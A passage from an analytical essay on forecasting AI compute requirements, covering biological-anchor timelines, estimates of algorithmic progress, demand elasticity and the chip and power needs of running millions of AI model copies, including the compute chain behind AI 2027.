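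Alexander writes that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and her successor Tom Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. The 3.6 figure is doubtful, because he also gives it as the measured growth in physical compute alone, and Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.4-fold a year. The forecast probably fell even further short than he suggests.

Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's approach and added a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of the research that improves AI. He measured capability by the share of tasks that AI could do, weighted by what people earned from those tasks in 2020. His central estimate was that going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. By Alexander's account, these changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

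John Crox checked Davidson's model against newer data in 2025, and Alexander took most of his figures from that check. Alexander writes that with Epoch AI's growth rates the model gives AGI in 2030. But those rates alone moved Crox's date for full automation only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², measured with 2022 methods. He reached the lower figure by assuming that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks and counting upwards from there. The new growth rates and the lower requirement together gave late 2028, and the average across his scenarios was 2030.

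Crox called the second change more debatable and admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with evidence. His conservative scenario assumed that the systems of 2024 could do 1% of the tasks and that reaching the rest would take a larger increase in compute, which put the requirement at 10³⁵ FLOP, 500 times higher. So the corrected forecast combines measured growth with a guess about the requirement. That guess affects infrastructure more than dates. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a 500-fold increase in the requirement delays the date by less than three years, but training the model now would take 500 times the chips and power.

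Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis might have exposed the weak input. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had complained that Cotra's model was overconfident because she entered single values for price trends and algorithmic progress instead of ranges. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed that such a large forecast relied on a single paper about image classifiers for its estimate of algorithmic progress.

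### Whether biology can supply the number

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the approach itself, in arguments that Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, quotes at length in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky argued that a brain and an AI system use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He added that the first successful design might not even have the properties Cotra was estimating. As a warning, he cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had used the brain's computing power to forecast human-level AI for 2010–2020. He also noted that Cotra's median was exactly thirty years away, and that according to an old joke, forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away.

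Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had misread the report's purpose. Cotra estimated when one expensive route would become affordable, and if somebody finds a cheaper route first, AI arrives sooner. Karnofsky makes the same case to other sceptics in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. As for the thirty years, he said his own median was forty and that other readers of the report had arrived at fifteen or less. That spread rebuts the joke, but it also shows how loosely the report constrained its readers' forecasts.

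Yudkowsky replied to the argument about bounds that a route only sets an upper bound if it works, and he suspected that a scaled-up GPT model would stop improving at around the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to the GPT design probably would work. Karnofsky looks closer to right on this so far. Alexander finds that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. However, Yudkowsky's expectation of a date before 2050 looks better than Cotra's median.

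An upper bound is much less useful for planning infrastructure than for thinking about dates. If a transformative model takes at most 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, a utility knows the most power it might have to supply for training, but not how much to build. If a method that needs less compute works, Karnofsky's bound still holds, but a utility that built for the bound would have idle power stations.

A 2026 rejoinder to Alexander sided with Yudkowsky. Its author accepted that a chain of rough guesses can work, but argued that one guess with no connection to reality ruins the whole product, and that averaging it with others only hides the problem. The main example was the nematodes. Alexander had defended the extreme anchors by arguing that they cancel out, leaving the plausible medium-horizon anchor near the average. They do cancel, since the midpoint between 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ on a logarithmic scale is about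 3 × 10³⁴, the medium-horizon median. But Cotra had no reason to expect errors in a count of worms to offset errors in a count of childhood brain activity, so the rejoinder seems right that this agreement is no evidence for the medium-horizon figure.

David Schneider-Joseph raised another complaint in a comment on the review, and Alexander reprinted the comment in *Open Thread 422*. To estimate how far machine learning lagged behind the brain, Cotra had compared kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they could hardly measure the state of machine learning in 2020.

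The requirements remain largely untested, because there is no agreement that a transformative model exists yet. If algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by 3.0 a year, the largest run of 2025 was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. That exceeds the median for the lifetime anchor, which now looks too low. At the same growth rates, training runs would pass the short-horizon median in about 2028.

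Alexander already rejects the short-horizon anchor because AI systems can do tasks lasting hours and still aren't AGI. But he is using the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is how long feedback takes during training. She allowed that a model trained on short-horizon problems might pick up longer skills. Models trained largely to predict the next word can now work for hours, which if anything favours her short-horizon anchor, though developers also train them on longer tasks.

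### Choosing a score to aim for

A forecaster who uses the fitted line instead of biology still has to choose S*, and there is no agreed score for "AGI" or "automated researcher". Alexander reports a guess by the forecasting group AI Futures that AI systems could start seriously improving themselves once their time horizon reached somewhere between a few weeks and a few months. If that means 80 to 500 working hours, the range spans about 2.6 doublings. If we again assume that each doubling takes half an order of magnitude of effective compute, reaching the top of the range takes about 20 times as much compute as reaching the bottom. Alexander also warns that the horizon that matters in practice might look quite different on the chart published by METR, the research organisation that measures time horizons.

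Benchmarks also stop being useful when the best models answer nearly every question correctly, because the scores no longer separate them. Researchers then move to a harder test. To extend the old trend line, a forecaster needs enough models that were scored on both tests to convert one scale into the other. Fabricio Costa's *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examines two such conversions. It is a single-author preprint based on 62 AI systems that Costa selected, so its percentages don't describe the whole field.

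METR replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon measurements with version 1.1, and Costa found seven systems with results on both. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A forecaster who takes the slope from the old version and the target from the new one will therefore overestimate the compute required. If the target is five orders of magnitude away, the forecaster will calculate six, an overestimate of about tenfold. The conversion is uncertain because it rests on only seven systems. Costa's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the overestimate in this example could be anything from about 25% to nearly ninetyfold. He calculates that detecting a 10% difference between the scales would take about 31 systems.

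His other comparison, between the multiple-choice test MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, depends as much on how the scores are transformed as on the models. Using six systems tested on both, he got a slope of about 1 with one standard transformation and about 2 with another.

### Too few points for the line

Costa set out to forecast capability milestones from training compute but gave up because the public data were insufficient. Of his 62 systems, 43 have a published estimate of training compute and 26 have a METR time horizon, but only seven have both.

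Which figure is missing depends largely on whether a system's weights are openly available. All 35 systems with open weights have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon. The 27 closed systems include all 26 with a horizon, but 19 of the 27 have no compute estimate. A forecaster can still draw a line through the seven systems with both figures, but they cluster in time, so the line can't separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, better data or more computation at run time. Developers may have much fuller records, which would let them estimate b better than outsiders can.

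Capability measurements also come from few sources. METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, about 73%. If its tasks suit AI systems unusually well, all 52 results share that bias, so they aren't 52 independent checks.

### When longer reasoning replaces training

Since about 2024, developers have also improved results by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A score then depends on two kinds of compute:

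S = a + b × log₁₀(C) + c × log₁₀(R)

R is the running compute the model uses on each task, and c is the number of points that a tenfold increase in R adds. The equation has no single solution for C, because the C required depends on R. If we assume that b is 15 and c is 5, using ten times as much running compute on each task adds 5 points, so the developer can reach the same score with less than half the training compute.

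The rejoinder to Alexander treats this as the sort of change Yudkowsky had predicted. It estimates that GPT-5 took less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. A forecaster who fitted a line to the earlier models and read off the compute needed for GPT-5's capabilities would probably have overestimated it. Alexander considers the change real but too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. That is reasonable when forecasting a date with a model like Cotra's, but less reassuring for someone ordering chips, because a factor of ten means ten data centres instead of one.

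There is some evidence that longer reasoning accounts for little of the recent progress. Using METR's data, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share has not risen as the models have improved. Capping the amount spent on each task barely slowed the trend. The 3% covers only successful attempts, so if failures cost as much, the figure at a 50% success rate is nearer 6%. Even at 6%, a developer could spend about sixteen times as much on each task before the AI system cost as much as a person. Spending more per task could make up for a smaller training run, but the developer would then need more chips for every copy it operates.

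## Efficiency gains: how far they lower the requirement and raise use

Cotra's date was too late mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. Six years later, researchers' central estimates of the rate still range from about 2-fold a year to about 60-fold. They differ partly because the data are poor and partly because they measure different things. Only some of the estimates belong in a requirement chain.

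### How researchers estimate the rate

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress indirectly. They measure how much models have improved, subtract the improvement due to extra training compute, and credit the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra inputs don't explain. Any error in the compute or performance figures also affects the estimate of algorithmic progress.

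Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to separate efficiency gains from the effect of added compute. Researchers can pick a level of performance and track how quickly the minimum training compute needed to reach it falls, usually by fitting a line to a handful of models. Or they can fit an equation relating performance to compute and time across many models, which uses more data but gives a wrong estimate if the equation is wrong.

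The usual figure of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted an equation to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every 8 months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, but Epoch AI gives a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64 after an update to the data. They also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high, and one of the paper's authors has called the objection potentially devastating. The estimate also stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it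 leaves out the reasoning training that developers have relied on since.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one score per model, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

S = k × ln(C) + m

where S is the score, C the physical training compute, k the slope and m the quality of the methods. If m rises by Δm in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δm/k). They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within each generation Meta had trained several sizes with the same recipe. The average slope was 0.168 and m rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a factor of about 6.

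The estimate is again sensitive to the slope, which appears in an exponent. The Llama 2 slope of 0.20 gives a factor of 4 a year, and the Llama 3.1 slope of 0.12 gives a factor of 20. Each slope comes from only four models. Allowing for statistical error as well widens the range to between 1 and 50.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 to track how quickly the smallest training run that reaches each of several existing scores shrank. The median across scores was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60. Individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000, some based on only two or three models. A critic in the comments thought this spread showed that the method was unreliable, but still predicted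 a nearly thirteenfold fall over the following year for one score. The author expected an overall factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Matching an existing capability is easier than reaching it first, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. A developer aiming for a capability that no model has yet reached has no teacher to copy, so a forecaster shouldn't use the rates of 16 or 60 to discount the compute for the first automated researcher. Those rates are better suited to estimating how soon a second or third company could afford one.

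Efficiency estimates that agree may still measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three figures of 3 to 4 times a year and notes that two are about training while the third is about running finished models, so they don't confirm one another. Estimates of how much methods matter also depend on the performance target chosen. In Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress*, methods appear to matter little for an easy target, because early models could reach it with more compute alone, but appear to account for nearly all the progress toward a hard one.

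### Gains that arrive only with scale

A requirement chain assumes that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed by a factor that grows with time, whatever the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by training small models with older and newer components. Most of the individual changes they tried saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer that language models now use, made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for changes they didn't test, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times at small scale, while the 2024 estimate implied a gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

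They then compared LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at one level of prediction error to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data.

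If that is right, the discount depends on the size of the run. A developer who cannot get more chips loses the extra compute and also much of the algorithmic progress that would have come with it. The measured rate also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large Transformers that all have the same later improvement. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. This is a problem for forecasters because they state a requirement in terms of today's methods, then discount it at a rate that researchers measured partly against the methods of 2012.

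Epoch AI notes, however, that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude of compute, and that the experiments didn't test improvements in training data, which may matter more than design. In a small-scale experiment reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) found that replacing GPT-2's training text with a modern filtered collection made a bigger difference than replacing its design with that of a recent open model. Epoch AI also points to a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Its best guess for the efficiency gain across all training, including the later stages, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

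### What the choice does to a requirement

Suppose a capability would take 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods and a developer wants it in three years. The table below uses the same assumptions as the first toy calculation: H100s running at 40% of peak for 100 days, 1 kilowatt per chip and $50 billion per gigawatt.

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Total after three years | Physical compute (FLOP) | Chips | Power | Cost |
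|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 3.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 million | 1.1 gigawatts | $54 billion |
| 6 | 216 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 134,000 | 134 megawatts | $6.7 billion |
| 16 | 4,096 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 7,100 | 7 megawatts | $350 million |

The top row implies one of the largest data centres in the world. The bottom row implies a training run barely larger than GPT-4's, and is included mainly to show the effect of applying a catch-up rate to a capability that nobody has reached. Even rates of 3 and 6 give requirements that differ eightfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, which compounds to between 8 and 216. Epoch's interval of 2 to 50 compounds to between 8 and 125,000, which is too wide to be much use when ordering transformers for a substation.

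The same choice affects forward forecasts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from better methods, and rounds the result down to a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute. It also mentions the estimate of 6. Using 6 instead of 3 for better methods would double the yearly growth factor and give eight times as much effective compute after three years.

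### A mismatch between the curve and the discount

The table takes the requirement of 10²⁹ FLOP as given. If the forecaster got that requirement by fitting a curve to recent models, they have already used an estimate of algorithmic progress, and changing that estimate partway through the forecast produces a different kind of error.

Suppose a capability index rises 15 points a year while physical training compute grows fivefold each year. If both trends continue, reaching a target 30 points away takes two years and 25 times the compute.

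If algorithmic progress is 3-fold a year, effective compute has been growing 15-fold a year. A gain of 15 points, which takes one year, therefore requires 15 times as much effective compute, and a gain of 30 points requires 225 times as much. Two years of better methods supply a factor of 9, which leaves a factor of 25 for physical compute. If algorithmic progress is 6-fold a year, effective compute has been growing 30-fold a year, and a gain of 30 points requires 900 times as much. Better methods then supply a factor of 36, which again leaves 25. A higher efficiency estimate raises the effective compute required and the contribution from better methods by the same factor, so the physical compute required stays the same.

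It stops cancelling if the forecaster takes the curve from one source and the discount from another.

| | Discount with 3 a year | Discount with 6 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Curve fitted with 3 a year | 25 times | 6.25 times |
| Curve fitted with 6 a year | 100 times | 25 times |

If methods have improved faster than people thought, then past gains owed more to methods and less to chips. A forecaster therefore needs to refit the old curve relating chips to capability, as well as update the discount for efficiency. It is easy to update only the discount and wrongly conclude, for example, that the target needs a quarter of the chips previously forecast.

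The Llama slopes show the same cancellation in real data. Frontier scores rose by about 0.55 a year in Ho and colleagues' data, or about 1.1 over two years. Depending on which Llama generation supplies the slope, better methods cut the compute needed for that gain by a factor of between 16 and 400. But the physical compute still needed varies only between about 12 and 18 times the starting amount. Forecasters who use the same slope for both estimates can therefore be very wrong about algorithmic progress and still forecast chip needs tolerably well.

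The protection holds only while the trend continues. If physical compute stopped growing, better methods would have to supply the whole gain in the example. That would take 4.9 years if methods improved threefold a year, and 3.8 years if they improved sixfold. It would take longer if most gains arrive only with scale. The cancellation also doesn't apply to a requirement that comes from a source other than the curve, such as Cotra's biological anchors.

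### A fixed capability and a moving frontier

The calculation so far covers only the cost of one capability. Forecasting total investment also requires an estimate of how much developers will spend on the best system they can build at the time. That spending can rise even as the cost of any given capability falls sharply.

In January 2025, investors had to weigh lower chip requirements against the prospect of higher use. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had reported in a December technical paper that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. On 20 January it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed nearly as well as o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. A week later, amid fears that AI would need far fewer chips, Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in a day,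 reducing its market value by nearly $600 billion.

DeepSeek's report made clear that the $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments, which can cost more than the final run. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, with the rest split between training runs and serving users. Comparing DeepSeek's final run with an American company's whole budget therefore exaggerates the efficiency gain. Fast algorithmic progress, probably with some distillation, makes the rapid catch-up less surprising. But even at a 60-fold gain per year, four months bring only a fourfold saving.

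Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft more than doubled their planned capital expenditure between 2025 and 2026. They were already expanding, so the increase is hard to attribute to DeepSeek. But a forecast of infrastructure investment cut in proportion to DeepSeek's training cost would have been far too low.

In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI (2025) judged that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was still much better, scoring 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale against 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a gap of about a year's progress at the frontier. Transformer calculates in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the hundredfold jumps between earlier GPT models.

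Epoch AI attributes the dip to OpenAI focusing on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and using a smaller model. Epoch expected the dip to be temporary, probably ending with GPT-6. Post-training had become a cheaper way to improve models, but a developer can scale it up until it is expensive too.

Prices have also fallen quickly, but only part of the fall comes from better methods. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites a more than 280-fold fall between late 2022 and late 2024 in the cost of matching GPT-3.5 on one benchmark, or roughly 17-fold a year. But prices per token (a word or part of a word) can overstate the savings, because newer models often produce many more tokens per answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore multiplied prices by the number of tokens each model used to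 complete a benchmark. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. When they included only open models, where competition keeps margins thin, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the remaining fall, attributed to better methods, was about 3-fold a year.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model through a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both can happen: if computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the best score costs ten times more. The rate of increase is very uncertain because it is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. The importance of extra spending also varies by benchmark. Holding cost constant roughly halves the rate of progress on GPQA-Diamond, a set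 of graduate-level science questions, but makes much less difference on the mathematics and software benchmarks.

### When cheaper use means more computing

Whether efficiency lowers or raises total computing depends on how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Write it as ε and assume it stays constant. If the price falls to a fraction p of its old level, use rises by a factor of p^(−ε), and total spending changes by

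p × p^(−ε) = p^(1 − ε)

Total spending rises if ε is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. If developers pass on their savings in full, the same formula gives the change in total running compute. With a tenfold fall in price and an elasticity of 0.5, use roughly triples and total compute falls by two thirds. With an elasticity of 1.5, use rises 32-fold and total compute triples. The rebound effect occurs in both cases but outweighs the saving only in the second. Economists call that outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal.

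Small differences in elasticity have a large effect on total computing when efficiency improves this quickly. If efficiency improves sixfold a year for three years, an elasticity of 0.8 cuts total computing to about a third of its starting level, and one of 1.2 roughly triples it.

OpenAI's revenue growth suggests an elasticity above 1, but an estimate based on it probably overstates the response to price. The revenue run rate grew about 3.3-fold a year between February 2024 and June 2025, while the price of fixed performance was falling 5- to 10-fold a year. If lower prices were the only cause of that growth, the elasticity would be between about 1.5 and 1.75. But the models also became much better, and more people learned to use them.

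To separate these causes, we would need cases in which the same model became cheaper and nothing else changed. Such cases are scarce among the leading closed models. Gundlach and colleagues found only one price change for a proprietary model in their data, because developers usually cut prices by releasing a new model. So although spending rose as prices fell, we can't tell from that whether ε is above 1.

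The benchmark costs are evidence of a different kind of rebound. Because a benchmark has a fixed number of questions, a higher cost comes from using larger models and letting them reason for longer. In the running half of the requirement chain, that raises r, the computing power each copy takes, even if n, the number of copies, stays the same. However, the average cost of running the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly flat.

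There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that cheaper computing will always be used. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a set of interdependent tasks, only some of which AI can do. When AI labour becomes cheap, the remaining human tasks limit research output. Under his baseline assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another, a laboratory whose AI systems can do half the tasks could raise its output at most about sixfold, however many copies it ran. If they could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be more than 350-fold. These limits are very sensitive to the substitution assumption, and across the full range he considers, the limit for half the tasks runs from 2-fold to about 60-fold.

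In a model like this, efficiency gains alone eventually stop raising demand, because another copy of the same system adds almost nothing. Better capability raises demand again because it gives the copies more to do. A forecast for a fixed system should therefore assume that the rebound fades at some point, but a forecast for the whole industry has to allow for new systems arriving before then.

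## From AI work to the computing power that runs it

A forecast that AI systems will do researchers' work in 2028 implies a need for computing power both to create the model and to keep running it. The amount needed to run it depends on how much work the systems do.

### The cost of a million copies

A language model writes one token at a time, so the FLOP per second that each copy takes is its tokens per second multiplied by the FLOP per token. Each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. (Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and those are the active ones.) The number of chips is then

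chips = copies × tokens per second × FLOP per token / (chip speed × share of that speed achieved)

Engineers call the share of peak speed that a chip delivers its achieved utilisation. Suppose 1 million copies of a model with 200 billion active parameters each write 50 tokens a second, at 10% utilisation. Each token takes 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the copies need 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in total. An H100 peaks near 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and delivers a tenth of that, so the job takes 200,000 H100-equivalents, with five copies sharing each one. In under eight months the copies would perform as many operations as it took to train Grok 3.

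| Change to the example | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| None | 200,000 |
| Utilisation of 40%, as in the training examples | 50,000 |
| Utilisation of 1% | 2 million |
| Ten times as much reasoning per task, for the same amount of finished work | 2 million |
| Ten times the speed per copy, with utilisation unchanged | 2 million |
| Ten times the speed per copy, with utilisation down to 2% | 10 million |

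Utilisation deserves the most attention because its plausible range is so wide, and because it changes when the forecaster changes the speed.

### Why utilisation is low

To write a token, a chip has to move the model's parameters from its memory to its processors. The rate at which it can do this is its memory bandwidth. An H100 can move about 3.6 terabytes a second and perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly 280 operations for every byte it moves. If each parameter takes up one byte, serving a single copy uses only 2 operations per byte, so the processors are idle more than 99% of the time.

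Operators get around this by serving many copies together, so that the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. With 100 copies, the chip performs 200 operations per byte of parameters. That would be excellent if it read only parameters, but for every new token it must also reread each copy's KV cache, a stored record of what that copy has read and written. Copies working on different things can't share this cache, and it grows with the length of the task.

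Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much this matters by modelling the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 as if they all ran Kimi K2.6. This open model is about as capable as GPT-5 and has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Epoch fitted its equations to 111 benchmark runs and found that chips achieved about 65% of their advertised computing speed when computation was the limit, but only 30% of their advertised bandwidth when data movement was the limit.

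The first two columns below come from Epoch. The third shows the operations needed to write those tokens as a share of the chips' peak speed, assuming the chips are equivalent to about 8 million H100s. The fourth uses that share in the example.

| Input tokens per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, all chips | Implied utilisation | H100-equivalents for a million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
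| 8,000 | 20 billion | 16% | 125,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 5% | 420,000 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 0.4% | 5 million |

So the 10% in the example suits short requests, but it could be 25 times too high for an agent working through a large codebase. The utilisation in the last row is probably too low, though, because Epoch treated every request as new, whereas an agent that returns to the same conversation can reuse much of its stored input. It is also low partly because of the work of reading the input, which the formula doesn't count.

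The number of chips needed also depends on how fast each copy runs. An operator can speed up each copy by serving fewer at once, but then fewer copies share each reading of the parameters. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, measured this on the open model GLM 5.3. As speed per user rose from 152 to 274 tokens a second, output per chip fell from 15,727 to 3,637 tokens a second, so a copy running 1.8 times as fast needed nearly eight times as many chips.

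H100-equivalents are a poor unit for this half of the chain because they compare peak operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* cautions that real performance can diverge from such specifications. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips, according to its *AI chips*. Epoch's *Data Insights* reports that on this index the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who counted only operations would have underestimated that year's growth by a factor of about 1.8. As recently as May, Epoch had modelled the two as growing at nearly the same rate, 3.4-fold a year.

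Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, avoids the utilisation estimate by replaying real coding sessions on a system and counting how many agents it can serve at once per megawatt. This seems a better way to get from AI work to computing power when the model already exists, but a forecaster still has to guess how large the automated researcher of 2028 will be and how much text it will need to process.

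### The chain behind AI 2027

Dean (2025) worked out the fullest chain of this kind in *Compute Forecast*, written for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research that year. He starts with the world's supply of chips, and expects chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and production to grow 1.65-fold. The world stock would then grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. He expects the leading company's share to rise from about 5% to between 15% and 20%.

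He then divides that company's computing power among its uses. He calls this split a best guess, and the last column assumes the company is racing its competitors.

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 13% |
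| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean converts the 6% into a number of copies using memory bandwidth instead of FLOP. He imagines a specialised 2027 chip with 100 times an H100's computing speed, 200 times its bandwidth and 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model of 10 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 5 terabytes. After a reserve, that leaves 11 terabytes for the copies' caches, enough for 440 copies at 25 gigabytes each. The chip must read these 16 terabytes of parameters and caches to generate each token, and it can do so 45 times a second.

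A thousand such chips could therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. If the operator instead spread each model over ten chips and served only ten copies on it, there would be 1,000 copies writing 1,350 tokens a second each. Dean picks points between these extremes: 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027, and 600,000 at 430 by the end of the year, when he expects better methods to have shrunk the model to 2 trillion parameters. (His summary has about a million copies at 500 words a second, at least twice the total output in his table.)

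By the FLOP formula, the early-2027 copies would need 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, but the 400,000 H100-equivalents that Dean gives them peak at 4 × 10²⁰. Shorter number formats can raise a chip's peak speed, perhaps fourfold at the half-byte precision he assumes. The chips would still have to run at 86% of that higher peak, well above the 65% in Epoch's fit. By the end of the year, the smaller model would need only 26%, which looks feasible. So his early copies are probably somewhat too fast or too numerous, and his later ones depend on the model getting five times smaller while becoming far more capable.

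Dean's hardware projections have been close so far. He projected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, and that about 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months. Dean projects 40 million for the end of 2026. If cumulative sales grow 2.6-fold during the year, they will reach about 52 million, so his projection may be too low.

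Dean's figures for the leading company, which he modelled on OpenAI, are also close. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million. That is about 11% of the running stock, compared with the 9% Dean assumed for around that time. To reach 20 million by the end of 2027, OpenAI's computing power would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year. It grew roughly fourfold in both 2024 and 2025.

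Part of that growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't go on indefinitely. There was plenty of room at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of running AI compute, and that the total is probably still less than half when the AI laboratories at Google and Meta are included. But if two developers start with 20% and their share grows by a third each year, they have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute can grow little faster than chip production allows.

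### Copies are not workers

How much work a copy of an AI model adds depends on which tasks it can finish and how much help it needs. By Epoch's figures, the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by December 2025 could have run between 10 million and 400 million copies of Kimi K2.6 at 50 tokens a second. If running each copy were the same as adding a worker, those chips would already have transformed the labour market.

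By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). People still set the research priorities, and over the previous six months they had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so the figure does not amount to three extra researchers per person. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November test on real tasks from Epoch's own work, in which none of the six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for an employee.

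The number of tokens each worker uses is also uncertain. Epoch estimated from press reports that Meta's employees averaged about 1 million output tokens a day. Some Apple engineers could spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. A copy writing 50 tokens a second around the clock produces 4.3 million a day. The example's million copies would therefore cover the AI use of about 4 million people at Meta's average, or about 170,000 at Apple's limit. These figures include only the computing used to assist people who are still doing their jobs.

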